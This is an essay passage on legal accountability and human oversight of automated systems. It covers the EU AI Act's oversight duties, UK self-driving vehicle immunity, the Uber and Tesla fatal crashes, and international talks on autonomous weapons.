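The first paragraph requires a provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The second says this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a vendor of software for shortlisting trainees should consider what happens if a manager uses it to decide on promotions.

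The third paragraph lets the provider build a measure into the system, where this is technically feasible, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The vendor could therefore make the software block a rejection until a recruiter has watched the recording, or it could tell employers in the instructions that somebody should watch it.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

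| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What the vendor might provide |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning that accents can affect scores, and monthly results by region |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder that people tend to accept a low score |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score for conscientiousness measures |
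| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that puts an applicant back on the list |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A way to suspend scoring before more letters go out |

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may exempt the police and border authorities. This is the only paragraph that requires somebody to carry out a check, since the rest of the article requires only that people be able to do so.

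A vendor could probably satisfy clause (b) with only a warning, but the human resources professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were warned too, and the discriminatory AI still affected whom they chose. A regulator who wanted more could cite the word "effectively" in the first paragraph of Article 14 and argue that nobody can effectively oversee software if trained recruiters miss most of its planted errors. The article sets no minimum detection rate, so the argument would depend on technical standards and the courts.

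### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This resembles the rule that ability, authority and responsibility should match. Article 26 does not mention time, though a court could count time as support.

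Article 26 also leaves the employer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the vendor has indicated. An employer that has cut its reviewers from nine to four could cite this in its defence. The defence would be much weaker if the vendor's instructions required reviewers to spend five minutes on every rejection, because the employer must follow those instructions. But a vendor has little reason to write instructions that make its software expensive to use.

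The employer must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that normal use creates a serious enough risk, suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must tell applicants that the system is involved in decisions about them. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. An employer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted January's by December, when the fall in successful applicants from other regions became visible.

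All these duties belong to the employer as an organisation, and Article 26 does not make the recruiter personally liable. But *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expects that if a system causes harm, how far the overseer followed the instructions will matter. A badly staffed employer could use this to push blame onto the recruiter, making her a moral crumple zone.

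Legal duties can also move from one company to another. If the employer substantially modifies a high-risk system, it becomes the provider of the modified version and takes over the provider's obligations. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider must then supply documentation and technical access and disclose known limitations and failure modes. A duty like this would have helped when the vendor's data scientist knew about the accent problem and the head of recruitment did not, but this one would not have applied because the employer was a customer and had not become a new provider.

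### Postponed until 2027

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The two main reasons the legislators gave were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

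A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if the vendor sells one copy of its interview software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

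The exemption discourages the continued redesign that some people want from companies while a system is in use. A vendor may lose it by rebuilding its software to give recruiters better control, but keeps it by leaving a poor design alone. It is also unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design. If not, the software could learn a new bias and remain exempt.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, in force since February 2025, might apply to the interview software. The ban has limited exceptions, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The software analyses facial expressions, but the vendor would no doubt argue that creativity and conscientiousness are traits, not emotions.

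### Who owes the applicant anything?

Even when it applies in full, the AI Act will not settle who has to compensate the applicant. It provides for fines, which go to public funds. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them, but withdrew it in 2025. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, do cover software. They compensate people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job.

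The applicant would have to rely mainly on national law and equality law. EU equality law bans discrimination based on ethnic origin, but not discrimination against people from another region of the same country, so whether she has a claim may depend on where she lives. A breach of Article 14 or 26 might help her show that the vendor or the employer was at fault.

She may have a better chance of getting an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to ask a deployer what role the system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and what the main elements of that decision were. This is a limited legal form of answerability, since the employer owes the explanation whether or not it did anything wrong. But the right applies only if the system is classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the classification rules too.

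In a 2023 data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off. The court's reasoning could also apply to a vendor whose scores an employer merely approves.

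### A named party for every self-driving car

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, before it drives itself on the road. This entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives and will be named in a public register, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* by the law firm SHMA. It must also be of good repute and financial standing and able to fulfil its obligations, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* by CMS, another law firm. If a vehicle can travel with nobody on board able to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems.

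In other vehicles, the person who could take control but is not driving is the "user-in-charge". She is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light while she is reading.

Her immunity can continue after she takes over from the car. Suppose the car speeds towards a junction and hands her the controls half a second before it crosses a red light. She is still immune if the offence results from what the car did and she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. This answers Bainbridge's complaint about automation that hands control back when things have already gone wrong.

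The immunity has exceptions:

- The car has properly asked the user to take over, and the period for doing so has ended. She may still be immune if the offence results from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation.
- She has chosen to leave the car where it is illegally parked.
- The car has used a road without paying a required toll or charge.
- The self-driving feature is running where the authorisation does not allow it, because she has tampered with the equipment or knows that somebody else has.

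How well the immunity protects the user depends largely on how long they have to take over. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, the slowest driver needed 25.7 seconds. If an authorisation allowed only ten seconds, that driver would lose the immunity before regaining control.

The user keeps the duties she can fulfil. She commits an offence if, when the feature was switched on, it would have been obvious to a careful user that the car's condition made it dangerous to use. If someone dies as a result, she could face life imprisonment. This rule closely matches the duty van den Hoven gives pilots to check the cockpit before take-off.

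To rely on the immunity in a criminal trial, the user must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the period for taking over had not ended. The evidence will usually be in the car's data, so she may need records from a company that has an interest in her being found at fault.

The self-driving entity is not charged with dangerous driving in the user's place. Regulators can penalise it and suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives false safety information. Under a separate 2018 Act, the car's insurer must pay the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever is liable. If an honest company's car kills someone through an unforeseeable error, the family may get compensation and an investigation, but no conviction. Parliament has in effect accepted that sometimes no one may be held to blame, and has tried instead to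 prevent harm and ensure that victims are compensated.

Most of this has yet to take effect. In August 2024 the official text marked the whole part on criminal liability as not yet in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that two sections of that part took effect on 1 January 2026. They extend older offences, such as tampering with a vehicle, to cover the vehicle's software. According to Digital Policy Alert, rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, with a few exceptions. Neither step brought the immunity into force. The government has been aiming to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

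### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in November 2019.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay at this point, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. They had also disabled the Volvo's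 own emergency braking while their system was driving, and relied on the operator to prevent a crash.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB's list of contributing factors also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

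In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the death, so no civil court decided Uber's share of the fault.

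Vasquez had a clear duty, a working brake and several seconds to use it, so it would be too simple to call her a scapegoat. She had a better chance to intervene than the recruiter with 72 seconds per case. But it seems wrong that only she was held criminally responsible. Uber had made one person, alone in the car, the safeguard against errors its software was bound to make, and it rarely checked whether that safeguard worked. Those decisions gave Uber a meaningful share of the control, but no criminal court examined them.

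### Key Largo, 2019

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving his own Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot is a driver assistance system that steers and adjusts speed while the driver supervises. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

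Tesla had left final control with McGee, who could brake or steer at any time. The car checked whether a driver was paying attention by sensing pressure on the steering wheel. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored them too weakly and encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee admitted fault but testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

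In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation for the two victims at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

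The jury's division of fault seems to reflect who had control better than the result in Tempe did. McGee could have prevented the crash by keeping his eyes on the road, and Tesla could have made it less likely by restricting where Autopilot worked. The punitive damages complicate this, because they made Tesla's bill far larger than its share of the fault alone would have. Such damages are meant to punish and deter, and they can be many times higher than the harm a company caused in one case.

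The contrast with Uber is also largely due to the type of proceeding. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court must decide whether each defendant is guilty. The two cases therefore do not show that American law has become stricter with companies, although Tesla bore a share of the responsibility despite its reminders to drivers to stay attentive.

Britain's new Act would not have helped Vasquez or McGee much, because neither car would have qualified for authorisation as self-driving and neither driver would have had immunity. Uber's prototype still needed an attentive operator, and Autopilot requires constant supervision. The Act distinguishes firmly between cars that drive themselves and cars that assist a driver, but people are most likely to misjudge their role in cars that assist them. Controlling advertising is part of the answer. From 7 January 2027, regulations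 will restrict marketing terms for automated vehicles, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The restrictions seem intended to stop companies from selling assistance systems as self-driving.

### Diplomats and human control of weapons

No comparable rules exist for autonomous weapons, although the demand for meaningful human control began with them. States agree that the laws of war apply to these weapons but disagree about whether new rules are needed. The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. The Dutch chair of the talks explained in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that others think new rules are necessary to close supposed accountability gaps, since the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

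Criminal law can hold a commander responsible as an individual, but a war crime usually requires intent or knowledge. A commander who is merely reckless with an unpredictable weapon may therefore not have committed one. A treaty could help by requiring that the weapon be understood and tested beforehand.

The talks came close to writing down such obligations. In September 2026, a group of government experts from the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished three years of work on elements of a possible agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text, and references to design, development, predictability, reliability,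 explainability and traceability were removed. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

The text kept the value but dropped many of the norms that would have shown engineers how to design for it. These were serious losses for anyone who thinks responsibility has to be designed. A commander cannot exercise much judgment over a weapon whose behaviour she can neither predict nor understand, and without traceability investigators may be unable to find out who decided what.

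The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention's 128 states party decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

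Under the mandate agreed on 21 November, experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee the month before to support a call to negotiate. Some observers now favour talks outside the convention, where opponents would have no veto but might not join.

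Two days before the conference ended, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also describes the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A general could comply with the narrower version by approving an operation once and leaving the weapons to choose hundreds of targets.

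China's account was more general. Its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Even the broad version requires only human involvement, and a soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on would meet that requirement. It is still a useful political signal from two governments that compete in this technology, but nobody could use it to decide who should answer for an unlawful attack.

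### Does law complete design or replace it?

On one reading, designers give particular people knowledge and power, and the law completes the design by attaching duties and consequences to them. The British Act fits this reading best, because it relieves the user of responsibility for the driving while the car is in control but leaves her the duties she can still fulfil. The SCHUFA judgment also fits, since the court based its ruling on who had effectively made the decision.

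On the other reading, law makes design secondary. A legislature can require an insurer to pay the victims of every crash, even though the insurer has no control over the car, and regardless of how the car was designed. If lawmakers can settle responsibility by naming someone, engineers need not build it into the machine.

The second reading is right about compensation but little else. Parliament can assign the duty to compensate, but it cannot assign blame or a useful duty to explain in the same way, because both depend on facts that designers help to create, such as who could have stepped in and what the system recorded. For example, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find important data from the Key Largo crash, and acknowledged having the data only after the plaintiffs' expert had recovered a copy from the car.

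Rules about who pays compensation also influence whether companies design for control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker can add a better driver-monitoring system for $100 a car. Fitting it to 500,000 cars costs $50 million and prevents two crashes, each with damages of $129 million. If courts assign the company 33% of the fault, it saves about $85 million in compensation and has a financial reason to fit the system. If they assign it 10%, it saves about $26 million, less than the system costs. The company breaks even at about 19%, so a court that puts nearly all the fault on drivers makes the system a bad investment, even though it would prevent the same crashes.

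Hiring law could borrow from the British scheme by naming a party responsible for how the software scores people and protecting recruiters from blame for errors they had no realistic means of catching. Recruiters would still be responsible for what they could control, such as ignoring a clear warning. Employers could already promise much of this voluntarily, but a law would also bind those unwilling to do so. The scheme would need an equivalent of vehicle authorisation, with tests for bias and for how many planted errors reviewers catch at their intended workload. Without such tests, lawmakers would protect recruiters and approve the software without knowing whether anyone controlled it.
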